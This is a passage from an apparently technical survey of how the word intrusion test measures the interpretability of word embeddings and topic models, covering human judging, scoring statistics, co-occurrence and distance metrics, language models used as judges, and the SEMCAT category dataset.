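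A tester could restore the original condition by lowering the threshold as the number of columns grows. To exclude nine words in ten in an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, again assuming independence, the rule would have to require the intruder to be among roughly the top four words of another column. Such a word would have a clear theme, but that theme might be too close to the one under test. The 1,000-dimensional embedding of Murphy and colleagues has one dimension with the top words "raspberry", "peach" and "pear" and another with "peaches", "apricots" and "pears". If "apricots" has a value of zero on the first, the stricter rule could choose it as the intruder, and the judge would have to pick out one fruit among five others. The looser rule makes this unlikely because it draws from nearly half the vocabulary.

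## Human judges: how answers are collected and scored, and what they showed

Murphy and colleagues sent their questions to workers on Mechanical Turk, as Chang and colleagues had done with topics. Three workers answered each question, for one cent per answer. The experiment used 1,300 questions to test SVD and NNSE embeddings with 50, 300 and 1,000 dimensions, so the workers' pay totaled $39.

Later studies of embeddings collected about three answers per question, compared with eight in the original test. These later studies differ much more in who the judges were and how the researchers combined their answers, and both choices affect the score.

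### Who answers the questions

Subramanian and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk. They put six questions in each job and had three workers do every job. They report 5,400 annotated questions, which matches 1,800 different questions (300 for each of six embeddings) with three answers each.

Crowd workers earn money per answer, so some may click without reading. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) describes a way to filter out such workers in a survey about odd and normal sentences. Two of the researchers labelled 200 sentences per task in advance and used those they agreed on as control questions. They kept only the workers who had rated at least ten control sentences with at least 90% accuracy. On two of the three tasks, this cut the answers per sentence from at least ten to an average of fewer than three.

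Neither Murphy and colleagues nor Subramanian and colleagues describe such a check. Careless answers pull every score towards chance. Suppose careful readers solve 90% of an embedding's five-word questions, but 30% of the answers come from people clicking at random, who are right 20% of the time. The embedding then scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69%. An embedding at chance level still scores 20%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 70 points to 49.

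Faruqui and colleagues gave the same three judges 100 questions from dense embeddings and 100 from sparse ones. Each set was drawn equally from four embeddings. The judges found 61%, 53% and 56% of the intruders in the dense set, and 71%, 70% and 72% in the sparse set, so all three did better with sparse embeddings.

For *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) recruited 19 master's students in language technology to take a test in French, because they wanted to avoid using either a paid crowd or a few people who had helped build the system. Each student had an hour to answer 99 questions, 33 from each of three embeddings, and did not know which embedding a question came from. The students answered faster as the test went on, which suggests that people get used to the task, but the random order of the questions kept practice from favouring one embedding.

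### From three answers to one score

Faruqui and colleagues averaged their judges' accuracy, so every answer counts toward the score. Gupta and Rao must have done the same, because one of their scores is 32.67% on 100 questions with three judges each. That fits 98 right answers out of 300, whereas a vote on each question would give a whole percentage.

Murphy et al. and Subramanian et al. instead took a majority vote, counting a question as solved if at least two of the three workers picked the intruder. When all three picks differed, Subramanian et al. chose one at random.

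Voting can raise a score considerably. Suppose a question has five words, each judge independently has a 70% chance of finding the intruder, and wrong picks spread evenly over the other four words. The vote can then come out right in three ways:

- All three judges are right, with probability 0.7³ = 0.343.
- Exactly two are right, with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441.
- One is right and the other two pick different wrong words, with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² × ¾ = 0.142. The random choice then selects the right answer a third of the time, which adds 0.047.

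The total is 0.831, so judges who are right 70% of the time produce a score of about 83%. Pure guessing still yields 20%, since each word is equally likely to win the vote.

If the tester counts three-way splits as failures, the same judges score 78% and guessers only 10%. Murphy and colleagues do not say which rule they used. On their six-word questions, guessers would score 17% under the random rule and 7% if splits counted as failures.

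The gain from voting also depends on how the judges' 70% accuracy is spread across dimensions. If everyone finds the intruder in 62.5% of an embedding's dimensions and guesses on the rest because they are meaningless, the average accuracy is again 70%. Voting leaves it at 70%, because everyone already answers the clear questions correctly and a vote among people who are guessing is no more accurate than a single guess. Voting can even lower the score if the wrong answers concentrate on one tempting word. A reader therefore cannot convert an averaged score into a majority score without the individual answers.

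### Letting judges hesitate

In the tests so far, judges had to pick exactly one word. Prouteau and colleagues let the students mark each word as the intruder, a possible intruder or a word that fits. They tested SPINE and two versions of SINr, a method that links words occurring together into a network, finds clusters of closely connected words, and uses each cluster as a dimension. This is how the answers divided, in per cent:

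| Student's answer | SPINE | SINr, 22,807 dimensions | SINr, 4,708 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 36 | 31 | 35 |
| Torn between the intruder and another word | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Found all four words related | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Sure but wrong | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| Torn between two wrong words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Saw no connection | 19 | 14 | 15 |

The students were sure but wrong in 14% of their answers on SPINE, and in another 19% they saw no connection between the words. The usual forced-choice test would hide this difference by recording most of both as wrong answers. The first kind may come from a badly chosen intruder, while the second more likely comes from a dimension without a theme.

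The 36% for SPINE counts only confident answers, which partly explains why it is so far below the 75% that Subramanian and colleagues obtained with the same method. If students torn between two words had picked one at random and those who saw no intruder had guessed, about 51% of the answers on SPINE would have been right, 47% on the larger SINr embedding and 52% on the smaller one. These figures are still well below 75%, even though a guess is more likely to be right with four words than with five.

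Prouteau and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty mainly to vocabulary. Their embeddings covered 323,000 words, compared with about 15,000 frequent ones in the earlier study, so a dimension's top words could include uncommon ones. This is plausible, but the language, training text, judges and scoring also differed between the two studies.

*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* reports the same French experiment and compares SINr's 62% with the 26% that word2vec scored in English. The comparison is unfair to word2vec because the 62% includes the students who were torn and those who found no intruder, whereas the 26% counts only questions on which the vote selected the right word.

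### The scores

The table below gives the results as percentages. The results for Murphy and colleagues are for embeddings with 300 dimensions, and those for Prouteau and colleagues count only correct answers that the judges were sure of.

| Study | Words per question | Dense embedding | Sparse or non-negative embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 6 | SVD 46.33 | NNSE 92.33 |
| Luo and colleagues | 6 | word2vec 32.62 | NNSE 92.00, OIWE 61.40 and 94.80 |
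| Faruqui and colleagues | 5 | four embeddings 57 | SPOWV 71 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, from GloVe | 5 | GloVe 22.97 | SPOWV 28.18, SPINE 68.35 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, from word2vec | 5 | word2vec 26.08 | SPOWV 41.75, SPINE 74.83 |
| Templeton | 5 | FastText 31 | SPOWV 77, his own method 80 |
| Gupta and Rao | 5 | no score given | SPOWV 18 to 34, SPINE 24 to 33 |
| Prouteau and colleagues | 4 | not tested | SPINE 36, SINr 31 and 35 |

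In all five studies that scored both kinds of embedding, judges found more intruders in the sparse or non-negative ones. This is the most consistent result in the table, and it holds both for crowd workers and for the three judges used by Faruqui and colleagues.

However, non-negative values alone do not guarantee a high score. OIWE, the method of Luo and colleagues, is a version of word2vec's training algorithm that keeps every value at zero or above. The simple variant sets to zero any value that would turn negative, and judges found 61.40% of its intruders. The improved variant first shrinks the training step until only a few values would turn negative, and judges found 94.80% of its intruders.

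Interpretability also depends on the number of dimensions. NNSE scored 72% with 50 dimensions, 92.33% with 300 and 85.67% with 1,000. Murphy and colleagues suggest that each dimension of a small embedding has to represent several concepts, which would explain the low score at 50. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE became easier to interpret with 2,000 or more dimensions and harder with 500, but the larger version did much worse on other language tasks.

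SVD scored 44%, 46.33% and 27.67% at the same three sizes. An SVD embedding with 1,000 dimensions contains the 300-dimensional one as its first 300 columns. If those columns score 46.33% and the whole embedding scores 27.67%, the other 700 must average about 20%, which is close to chance. Some of the earlier SVD columns therefore have a theme people can see, but most of the later ones probably don't.

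### Giving judges the label

Templeton's method allows a variation on the test because its dimensions have names. Like SPOWV, it rewrites each dense vector as a combination of a few vectors from a dictionary. SPOWV learns the dictionary, but Templeton fills it with the vectors of 3,000 existing words and 11 grammatical properties, so a dimension built on the vector for "ant" is called "ant".

Some judges saw this label as a hint above the five words. Accuracy was 84% with the hint and 80% without it, a difference Templeton reports as statistically significant (p = .040). With the hint, judges can reject "devote" as the word least related to ants without first working out what "beetle", "insect", "bee" and "ants" have in common. The 84% therefore measures how well the labels fit the top words, and only the 80% is comparable with the 77% for SPOWV in the same experiment.

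### How much of a difference is noise

A score based on n independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true precision. This is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, in percentage points:

| True precision | 100 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. For two embeddings that score near 50% on 300 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 points. The 46-point gap between NNSE and SVD is far too large to be luck, but the 2.8-point gap between NNSE and the better OIWE embedding could easily be noise if each score comes from about 300 questions. GloVe's score of 22.97% is only 1.3 standard errors above the chance level, so by itself it is weak evidence that people saw any themes in its dimensions.

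Gupta and Rao used only 100 questions per embedding, which makes their results harder to interpret. They conclude that inserting marker words into the training text improves interpretability on two of their three text collections, but their data are compatible with no effect. The largest gain, from 24.33% to 31.00%, would be 1.8 standard errors even if all 300 answers to each set of questions were independent. On the third collection, which consists of news, both scores fell.

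### Agreement between judges

Judges' answers to the same question are usually not independent, because everyone finds a clear dimension easier than a meaningless one. Several studies therefore also report how often judges agree. Raw agreement is misleading because judges who guess sometimes agree by chance. With five words, at least two of three judges guessing at random will pick the same word 52% of the time.

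Fleiss' kappa, a statistic published in 1971, corrects for this. For each question, take the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer. With three judges this is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if only two do and 0 if all differ. The average over all questions is the observed agreement P. The expected agreement Pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each answer category, which is how often two answers would match if they had nothing to do with the question. Then

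κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected.

Subramanian and colleagues don't report kappa, but their figures allow an estimate. For SPINE vectors made from word2vec, at least two workers agreed on 91% of the questions and all three on 48%. The observed agreement is therefore 0.48 + (0.91 − 0.48)/3 = 0.62. If workers used the five positions on the screen equally often, the expected agreement is 0.2, and kappa is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the original GloVe vectors, so workers weren't just guessing there either.

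Faruqui and colleagues report a kappa of 0.40 for the dense embeddings and 0.45 for the sparse ones, which they describe as a rise from "fair" to "moderate" agreement. (The text of their paper also says that agreement rose from 57% to 71%. According to their table, these numbers are the average accuracy, and agreement rose from 70% to 77%.)

Their kappas are consistent with coding each answer only as right or wrong. With 57% of the answers right, two unrelated answers would match with probability 0.57² + 0.43² = 0.51, which gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.39, close to the published value. Under this coding, two judges who pick different wrong words count as agreeing. The 0.45 is therefore not comparable with the estimate of 0.53 for SPINE, which compares the words themselves, or with the kappas of 0.21 to 0.26 in the French study, where judges had three possible marks for every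 word.

Judges can agree on a wrong word, as most did with "taxis" in the original test, so high agreement does not imply high precision.

Kappa can also be used to estimate how much information the extra judges add. When the categories are right and wrong, kappa is roughly the correlation between two judges' results on the same question. Three answers with correlation κ carry about as much information as 3/(1 + 2κ) independent ones, or 1.7 when κ is 0.40. The 300 answers that Faruqui and colleagues collected on each kind of embedding are therefore equivalent to about 160 independent ones. The standard error of their 14-point difference is then about 5 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

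The same correction weakens Templeton's result for hints. His confidence intervals and p-values match what one would expect from about 750 independent answers per condition. If these were three answers to each of 250 questions, and judges agreed about as much as those of Faruqui and colleagues, the p-value for the hint would rise from .040 to about .14. The advantage of the labelled dimensions over SPOWV (84% against 77%, p = .00055) would remain significant, with a p-value of about .01.

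### One method, very different scores

SPOWV has been through the test in four studies, with scores from 18% to 77%. Sampling error cannot account for such a range. The studies differ in many ways:

| | Faruqui and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues | Templeton | Gupta and Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of SPOWV | 71 | 28 and 42 | 77 | 18 to 34 |
| Starting vectors | four dense embeddings | GloVe and word2vec | FastText | word2vec, trained on three specialised collections |
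| Dimensions of SPOWV | 500 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,030 to 1,390 |
| Dimensions tested | 25 with the highest variance per embedding | 300 at random | chosen at random | 100 at random |
| Judges | the same three people | Mechanical Turk workers | Mechanical Turk workers | three per question |

The studies also differ in their vectors and vocabularies. Subramanian and colleagues shortened SPOWV's vectors to the length of those from their own method, which they had tuned with an automatic coherence score. They describe SPOWV as non-negative, while Faruqui and colleagues ran their intrusion test on a version that allows negative values. Templeton's filter left only frequent words, whereas Gupta and Rao's vocabularies had between 46,000 and 132,000 words.

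The high scores come mostly from longer vectors, but they don't establish that SPOWV needs several thousand dimensions. Half of the questions that Faruqui and colleagues asked came from embeddings with 500 and 960 dimensions, and no study varied the length while keeping everything else the same. Choosing high-variance dimensions can't be the whole explanation for the high scores either, since Templeton chose his dimensions at random and got the highest score.

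Majority voting probably doesn't explain the gap, because it tends to raise scores, and Subramanian and colleagues, who used it, reported the lower scores. If their judges' errors were spread evenly, averaging would have lowered their scores from 28% and 42% to about 27% and 37%, slightly widening the gap.

Dense embeddings scored 57% in Faruqui and colleagues' study but only 23% to 31% in those of Subramanian and colleagues and Templeton, although all three studies showed five words per question. The questions in the first study were probably easier in general, or its judges better. That would help to explain its high score for SPOWV, but not Templeton's high score, because Templeton's dense baseline was low.

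Even the ranking of methods can change between studies. SPINE beat SPOWV by more than 30 points in the tests of Subramanian and colleagues. In Gupta and Rao's tests without marker words, SPINE led by 11 points on news, but SPOWV led by 4 on complaints about cars and by almost 10 on questions and answers from a website. A score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret unless the same judges have also tested a second method under the same rules, and the ranking may hold only for that kind of text.

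### When judges are hard to find

Comparing many methods in one experiment takes many questions. Park and colleagues produced 16 rotated embeddings with 300 dimensions each. One question per dimension would have required 4,800 questions and 14,400 answers, not counting those for the original vectors or SPOWV. They considered this impractical and instead used a score based on distances between words. At one cent per answer, though, the pay would have been only $144.

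Researchers may struggle to find enough judges for specialised vocabulary, even with money to pay them. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) describes the intrusion test as very effective, but judges of biomedical words need to know what the words mean. Finding enough people with that knowledge was difficult and slow, so the researchers gave up on human judges and compared the dimensions with a large set of words already sorted into categories.

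## Letting a machine find the intruder

To answer an intrusion question, a program needs some measure of how closely words are related. Researchers have used counts of which words occur together in a large body of text, distances between the vectors of the embedding itself, and the answers of a language model. (Comparing a dimension with ready-made lists of semantic categories also saves the judges' time, but involves no intruder.)

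### Counting which words occur together

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of short stretches of text, typically ten words long, that contain the word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "rock" occurs in 1,000 out of a million stretches and "band" in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in about 2 stretches, and the PMI would be about zero. If both appear in 180, the ratio is 90 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is 4.5.

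A topic's score is the average PMI over all pairs of its top words. Newman, Noh and colleagues (2010) illustrate this in *Evaluating Topic Models for Digital Libraries* with "music", "band", "rock", "dance" and "opera". In Wikipedia, "rock" and "band" have a PMI of 4.5, "dance" and "music" 4.2, and "opera" and "band" 1.4. The average over all ten pairs is 3.2.

*Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010) tested 15 ways of scoring topics against human ratings. Nine people rated 237 topics from news articles and books on a scale from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). PMI based on Wikipedia was the most consistent method, with a rank correlation of 0.77 with the average rating on both collections. A single rater's correlation with the average of the other eight was 0.73 on news and 0.78 on books, so PMI predicted the group's ratings about as well as another person would.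 A method that counted a topic's words in the titles of Google results did slightly better on news (0.80) but much worse on books (0.51). Measures based on WordNet never exceeded 0.38 on news, partly because WordNet contains few names.

These people rated whole topics rather than looking for intruders. Newman, Noh and colleagues had a program do the intrusion task. They replaced one of a topic's ten top words with a top word from another topic, so a random guess would find the intruder 10% of the time. The program picked the word with the lowest average PMI with the other nine. In a topic about space, for example, it correctly picked "patient" from a list that included "earth", "moon" and "nasa".

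| Source of the topics | Intruders found |
|---|---|
| News articles | 70% |
| Abstracts of medical research grants | 57% |
| Books | 44% |
| Short descriptions of images | 27% |

Some of the questions were unfair, because the intruder did not need to have a low probability in the tested topic. For example, the intruder in a topic about HIV was "humans". No people answered the same questions, so the percentages don't show whether the program failed where a person would have.

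### Correcting for rare words

PMI favours rare words. If two words only ever occur together, then p(a, b) = p(a) = p(b), and their PMI is −log p(a), which grows as the words become rarer. Normalised PMI (NPMI) removes this effect by dividing by the largest value the pair could reach:

NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / (−log p(a, b))

NPMI runs from −1 for words that never occur together, through 0 for words that occur independently, to 1 for words that only occur together. In the made-up counts above, "rock" and "band" occur together in 180 stretches in a million, so −log p(a, b) is 8.6 and their NPMI is 4.5/8.6 = 0.52.

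Lau and colleagues show the difference between PMI and NPMI with two topics that every rater gave the top mark. One has the common words "album", "band", "music", "release" and "song", and the other has the rarer words "cell", "hormone", "insulin", "muscle" and "receptor". When both measures are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the topics' PMI scores are far apart, at 0.37 and 0.61, while their NPMI scores are close, at 0.56 and 0.59.

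### Predicting the judges' precision

Lau and colleagues then automated the original 2009 test, using the questions and answers that Chang and colleagues had collected. For each of the six words in a question, their program calculates how strongly it is associated with the other five. It uses PMI or NPMI and two conditional probabilities, which are how likely the word is when another one is present and the reverse. A learning algorithm uses these numbers to rank the words and pick the most likely intruder. The algorithm can be trained without human labels, since whoever builds a question knows which word is the intruder.

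The program predicts a precision for each topic, and these predictions can be averaged over a whole model. The table shows how they correlate with the human judges' precision when the word counts come from the same kind of text as the topics.

| | Wikipedia topics | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of nine models, with PMI | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| Averages of nine models, with NPMI | 0.936 | 0.831 |
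| Single topics, with PMI | 0.554 | 0.602 |
| Single topics, with NPMI | 0.573 | 0.612 |
| Single topics, one half of the judges against the other | 0.735 | 0.770 |

The high correlations in the first two rows are based on only nine models per collection. If those models were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.947, and from about 0.37 to 0.96 for 0.831. The program therefore probably ranks models much as people do, but nine models are too few to show that it would correctly rank models with similar scores.

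For single topics, the correlation is about 0.6, so the program accounts for little more than a third of the variation in the judges' precision. Averaging over 50 or more topics cancels many of these errors, which is why the results for whole models look so much better. Human precision is also noisy. Lau and colleagues collected extra answers for 600 topics and randomly split each topic's judges into two groups, whose scores correlated at about 0.75. The program's correlation is lower, so a researcher who wants to know whether a particular topic is readable is still better off asking people.

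Scoring only a topic's real top words, with no intruder, predicted the judges' precision about as well as the trained program did. The sum of NPMI over those words correlated with precision at 0.557 on Wikipedia topics and 0.634 on news topics. The similarity of the words' vectors, built from Wikipedia, did slightly better, at 0.639 and 0.649.

Intrusion precision and direct ratings of the same topic's coherence correlate at only about 0.65, so a program that predicts one perfectly may still be wrong about the other. In one question, the words were "choice", "count", "give", "i.e.", "simply" and "unionist". Every judge found the intruder, evidently "unionist", yet people rated the coherence of the rest of the topic at only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the words were "business", "company", "corporation", "cluster", "loch" and "shareholder". The judges tended to pick "loch", and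 only a quarter of them found the true intruder, though people rated the topic's coherence at 0.94.

### Where co-occurrence and people part ways

The correlations reported in 2014 made NPMI the standard way to compare topic models, and researchers largely stopped using human judges. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers that each proposed a neural topic model and claimed more coherent topics than earlier models. None reported a systematic human evaluation. Most used NPMI, but about three quarters did not explicitly state which text the word counts came from.

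Hoyle and colleagues tested whether NPMI still works for such models. They compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, fitting each with 50 topics to Wikipedia and to the *New York Times*. At least 15 crowd workers judged each topic on both the intrusion and rating tasks. They calculated that 15 is the minimum needed to detect realistic differences between models, so the eight judges per topic in the 2009 study were too few.

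D-VAE was clearly the best model by NPMI, and LDA was second. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI of a topic's top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. The models' scores were much closer together in the human evaluations. All the models had an intrusion precision between about 0.7 and 0.8. D-VAE did better on intrusion, and LDA did better on ratings.

Some of the topics on which NPMI and the judges disagreed most are easy to explain:

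| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Judges who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom, bath, taxes, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, deepest, esteemed | 0.38 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, governor | 0.09 | 100% |

The first topic comes from property listings and the second from death notices. The words within each constantly occur together in the *New York Times*, but a judge who isn't thinking of those sections may see little connection between "bedroom" and "taxes". The words within each of the last two topics are clearly related in meaning but may seldom occur within ten words of each other.

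NPMI also gave high scores to topics made of obscure words. Workers said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM but in only 70% for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of workers who did not know the words, D-VAE's precision rose substantially. A subject expert might therefore agree with NPMI more often than a crowd worker does. Even with those answers removed, however, the automated scores exaggerated the differences between models.

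To estimate how often a researcher would be misled, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150 and treated them as two competing models. When an automated score differed significantly between the sets, the intrusion results showed no meaningful difference in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the score and the text. Automated scores were somewhat better at predicting ratings, but even the best was wrong about a fifth of the time. A higher NPMI is therefore a reason to run a human test, but it can't replace one when two models are close.

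### Tuning an embedding on the score

Researchers also use an automated score to choose a model's settings, because it takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of versions. Subramanian and colleagues searched over SPINE's number of dimensions, its sparsity and the strength of its penalties, and kept the combination that did best on the coherence metric of Lau and colleagues. Settings that maximised coherence alone reproduced the original vectors badly and performed poorly on other language tasks, so the researchers only considered settings whose reconstruction error stayed below a limit.

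This does not invalidate SPINE's results in the human test, because the workers answered without seeing the metric. If tuning had produced dimensions that scored well on the metric but made no sense to people, the workers would have done poorly on them.

The tuning weakens the comparison with SPOWV. Subramanian and colleagues optimised SPINE for something close to the human test but, apart from the vector length, left SPOWV at the settings its creators recommended, which were chosen for performance on a word similarity task. SPINE's leads of 40 and 33 points in the human test are probably too large to come from tuning alone, but nobody has measured how large they would be if SPOWV had been tuned the same way. Hoyle and colleagues avoided this problem by trying 164 random settings for each of their three models and selecting each model's best by NPMI.

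### Measuring distances inside the embedding

For word embeddings, a program can skip the outside text and use the vectors themselves. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, reasoned that an intruder is easy to spot if it is far from the top words while the top words are close to one another. They choose the words by the rule of Murphy and colleagues and calculate

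DistRatio = (1/d) Σᵢ InterDistᵢ / IntraDistᵢ

where d is the number of dimensions, InterDistᵢ is the average distance from the intruder to the top five words of dimension i, and IntraDistᵢ is the average distance between those top words. Distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. Because the intruder is random, they repeat the calculation ten times and report the average.

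In the made-up table of fish and instruments from earlier, the top words of the first dimension are "trout", "salmon", "cod", "herring" and "bass", and the intruder is "violin". The distance from "trout" (2.1, −0.4, 0.1) to "violin" (−0.5, 1.9, −0.5) is √(2.6² + 2.3² + 0.6²) = 3.52. The average distance from the five fish to "violin" is 3.04. The ten distances between pairs of fish average 1.15, so the ratio for this dimension is 3.04/1.15 = 2.6.

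The word "bass" lowers this ratio considerably. It also names an instrument, so its vector lies far from those of the other fish and fairly close to that of "violin". Without it, the ratio for the remaining four fish would be 3.36/0.46 = 7.3. A person who reads "trout, salmon, cod, herring, bass" takes "bass" to be a fish, so including it hardly makes the question harder. Words with several meanings lower the ratio much more than they lower human accuracy.

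Sun and colleagues used DistRatio to compare six embeddings with 300 dimensions, including their own method, Sparse CBOW, which adds a sparsity penalty to a version of word2vec called CBOW:

| Embedding | Type | DistRatio |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | dense | 1.07 |
| CBOW | dense | 1.09 |
| Skip-gram | dense | 1.12 |
| SPOWV, made from CBOW | sparse | 1.24 |
| Sparse CBOW | sparse | 1.39 |
| NNSE | sparse, non-negative | 1.55 |

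The order is plausible, since people also find more intruders in sparse embeddings than in dense ones. But Sun and colleagues did not test any of these questions on people, so it is unclear how much human precision would differ, if at all, between values of 1.24 and 1.39.

The ratio also has no fixed chance level. By construction, the top words have similar, high values on the tested dimension and the intruder has a low one, so the intruder is slightly farther from the top words than they are from each other, even if every number in the embedding is random. With 50,000 words and independent, normally distributed values, the expected ratio is about 1.02 for 300 dimensions but 1.11 for 50. A random embedding with 50 dimensions would therefore score about as well as skip-gram with 300. It is unsafe to compare the DistRatio of embeddings with different numbers of dimensions without first working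 out this baseline.

A more basic problem is that the distances used to judge whether the top words belong together come from the same vectors that selected those words. Suppose a program randomly sorts the vocabulary into 300 groups and gives each word a large value on its own group's dimension and tiny values on all the others. The top words of every dimension will be very close together and far from any intruder, so the DistRatio will be very high, but people will find the intruders only by chance.

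This matters less when the competing embeddings share the same distances. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four versions of one 300-dimensional embedding that differ only by a rotation. The scores were 1.04 for ZCA, which rescales the original vectors without rotating them, 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for varimax, a rotation that concentrates each word's vector in a few large values, and 1.57 for ICA. Because the distances were the same, the scores could differ only through which words ranked at the top of each axis. The result is good evidence that ICA's axes pick out tighter groups of neighbours, though it still assumes that neighbours in the embedding are related in meaning.

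Measuring the distances in a second embedding, trained on other text, would avoid the circularity. For topics, Lau and colleagues computed vector similarities from Wikipedia rather than from the topic models, and these agreed with the human judges at least as well as the other automated scores did.

### Asking a language model

A language model can take the same word intrusion test as a person. Musil and Mareček tried this on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors and on the ICA components derived from them. Three people first answered 1,024 questions about each representation, two per dimension. Musil and Mareček then gave GPT-3.5 similar questions, using the prompt "Which word does not fit the following group of words?" and telling it to reply with a single word.

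Since the model's answers cost little, they could ask more questions. They made five for each end of a dimension, drawing the four related words at random from the top 20 instead of always using the top four. GPT-3.5 picked words in certain positions more often than others, so they asked each question five times, rotating the words to put the intruder in each position once. A question counted as solved if the model found the intruder at least three times out of five.

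These are the numbers of intruders found, out of 1,024:

| Judge | word2vec | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average of three | 317.3 (31%) | not tested | 425.6 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5, average of five sets | 291.5 (28%) | 273.7 (27%) | 467.1 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | not tested | 524 (51%) |

People, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all found the intruder more often in the ICA components than in the original dimensions. The gap was largest for GPT-4, at 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for GPT-3.5 and 11 for people. The GPT-4 figures come from a more limited test and have no error range.

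The agreement among the three people supports this too. On the ICA questions, all three picked the true intruder 190 times and the same wrong word 82 times. On the word2vec questions, they agreed on the true intruder 90 times and on a wrong word 120 times. Three people guessing at random would agree on the intruder about 8 times and on a wrong word about 33 times. (The paper gives 8 for both, but each question has four wrong words they could agree on.) So even in dimensions without a theme, some words look out of place to all three people.

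The chance level is 20% for people, but for the language models it depends on how they guess. A model that always chose the first word would find the intruder in exactly one of the five rotations, and so solve no questions. A model that guessed afresh each time would find it in at least three of the five on only 6% of the questions. A model that settled on an arbitrary word and stuck to it in every order would solve 20%. GPT-3.5's 28% on word2vec may therefore be further above chance than people's 31%.

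GPT-4's 524 correct answers on ICA slightly exceed the maximum of about 50% that Musil and Mareček expected if each component had one theme. Some of the extra answers may be luck, and some components may have a theme at both ends. The model might also pick out intruders by something other than the theme. For example, a verb intruder stands out among four nouns even if the nouns have nothing else in common.

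Musil and Mareček conclude that the automated test is a viable alternative to human judges, but add that researchers still need to find out which prompts and models make it reliable. The evidence for replacing people is weaker than it looks in the table. Only two embeddings were judged by both people and language models, so the two rankings had a 50% chance of matching by luck. The paper also doesn't report whether the language models solved the same questions as the people. Both could get the same total for an embedding while succeeding on quite different dimensions. Something similar happened with co-occurrence scores, which agreed with human results far better when averaged over a whole topic model than for single topics.

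Current models would probably find more intruders than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, but they would not necessarily be better stand-ins for people. Language models learn from far more text than any person reads, so they can connect rare technical terms or the surnames of minor celebrities. A crowd worker who doesn't know those words will fail on the same question. Using a very capable model therefore tests whether a dimension has any theme, rather than whether people can see it, which is what the original test measures.

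### Leaving out the planted word

*Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) describes a looser use of a language model, with no planted intruder. The prompt gives ChatGPT a topic's own top words and asks it to name the topic in one word and list every word that doesn't fit. If ChatGPT rejects |I| of a topic's m words, the topic scores 1 − |I|/m, so rejecting two words out of ten gives 0.8. The topic model's score is the average over its topics.

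This takes one request per topic and can reveal several misfits at once, whereas an intrusion question yields only one answer. But without a planted word, there is no right answer to check against. A language model that accepted every list would give every topic a perfect score, and the scores would not reveal the mistake. In an intrusion test, the same model would have to name a word and would score no better than chance.

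## Scoring dimensions against lists of semantic categories

People solve an intrusion question by finding a group that includes all but one of the words. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel and colleagues reason that if a dataset held every group people could form, a program could check whether a dimension's top words appear together in one of them. This would avoid paying judges for each new embedding. It would also use people's groupings to determine which words are related, whereas DistRatio uses the vectors being tested.

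No dataset can include every semantic category, because people can group words by almost any property. "Sun", "lemon" and "honey" share a colour, and "snail", "tractor" and "tortoise" are all slow. The researchers argue that a large enough set of categories still approximates human judgement well.

### A dataset of 110 categories

Their dataset, SEMCAT, began as 168 word lists on an educational website. They removed words that share only a formal property, such as being adverbs or compound words, and dropped a few lists they considered too specific, such as good luck symbols. They kept only words among the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. This left 110 categories with 6,559 different words. The average category has 91 words (standard deviation 56), so a word belongs to about one and a half categories on average.

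The categories mix several kinds of relation. The one for cars lists types of car, such as "jeep" and "taxi", while the one for art includes a person ("artist"), a tool ("brush") and an activity ("draw"). This mix suits a measure of interpretability, since judges in the original 2009 test easily connected words such as "artist" and "museum" that are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy.

An existing dataset, HyperLex, has far more categories (1,399) but only 1,752 different words, with about two words per category, which is too few to distinguish a theme from a coincidence. Its categories also cover only one relation, in which each member is a kind of the thing the category names.

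### From ranks to a score

The interpretability score needs one setting, λ, which determines how far down the ranking the program looks. For a dimension i and a category j with nⱼ words, the steps are:

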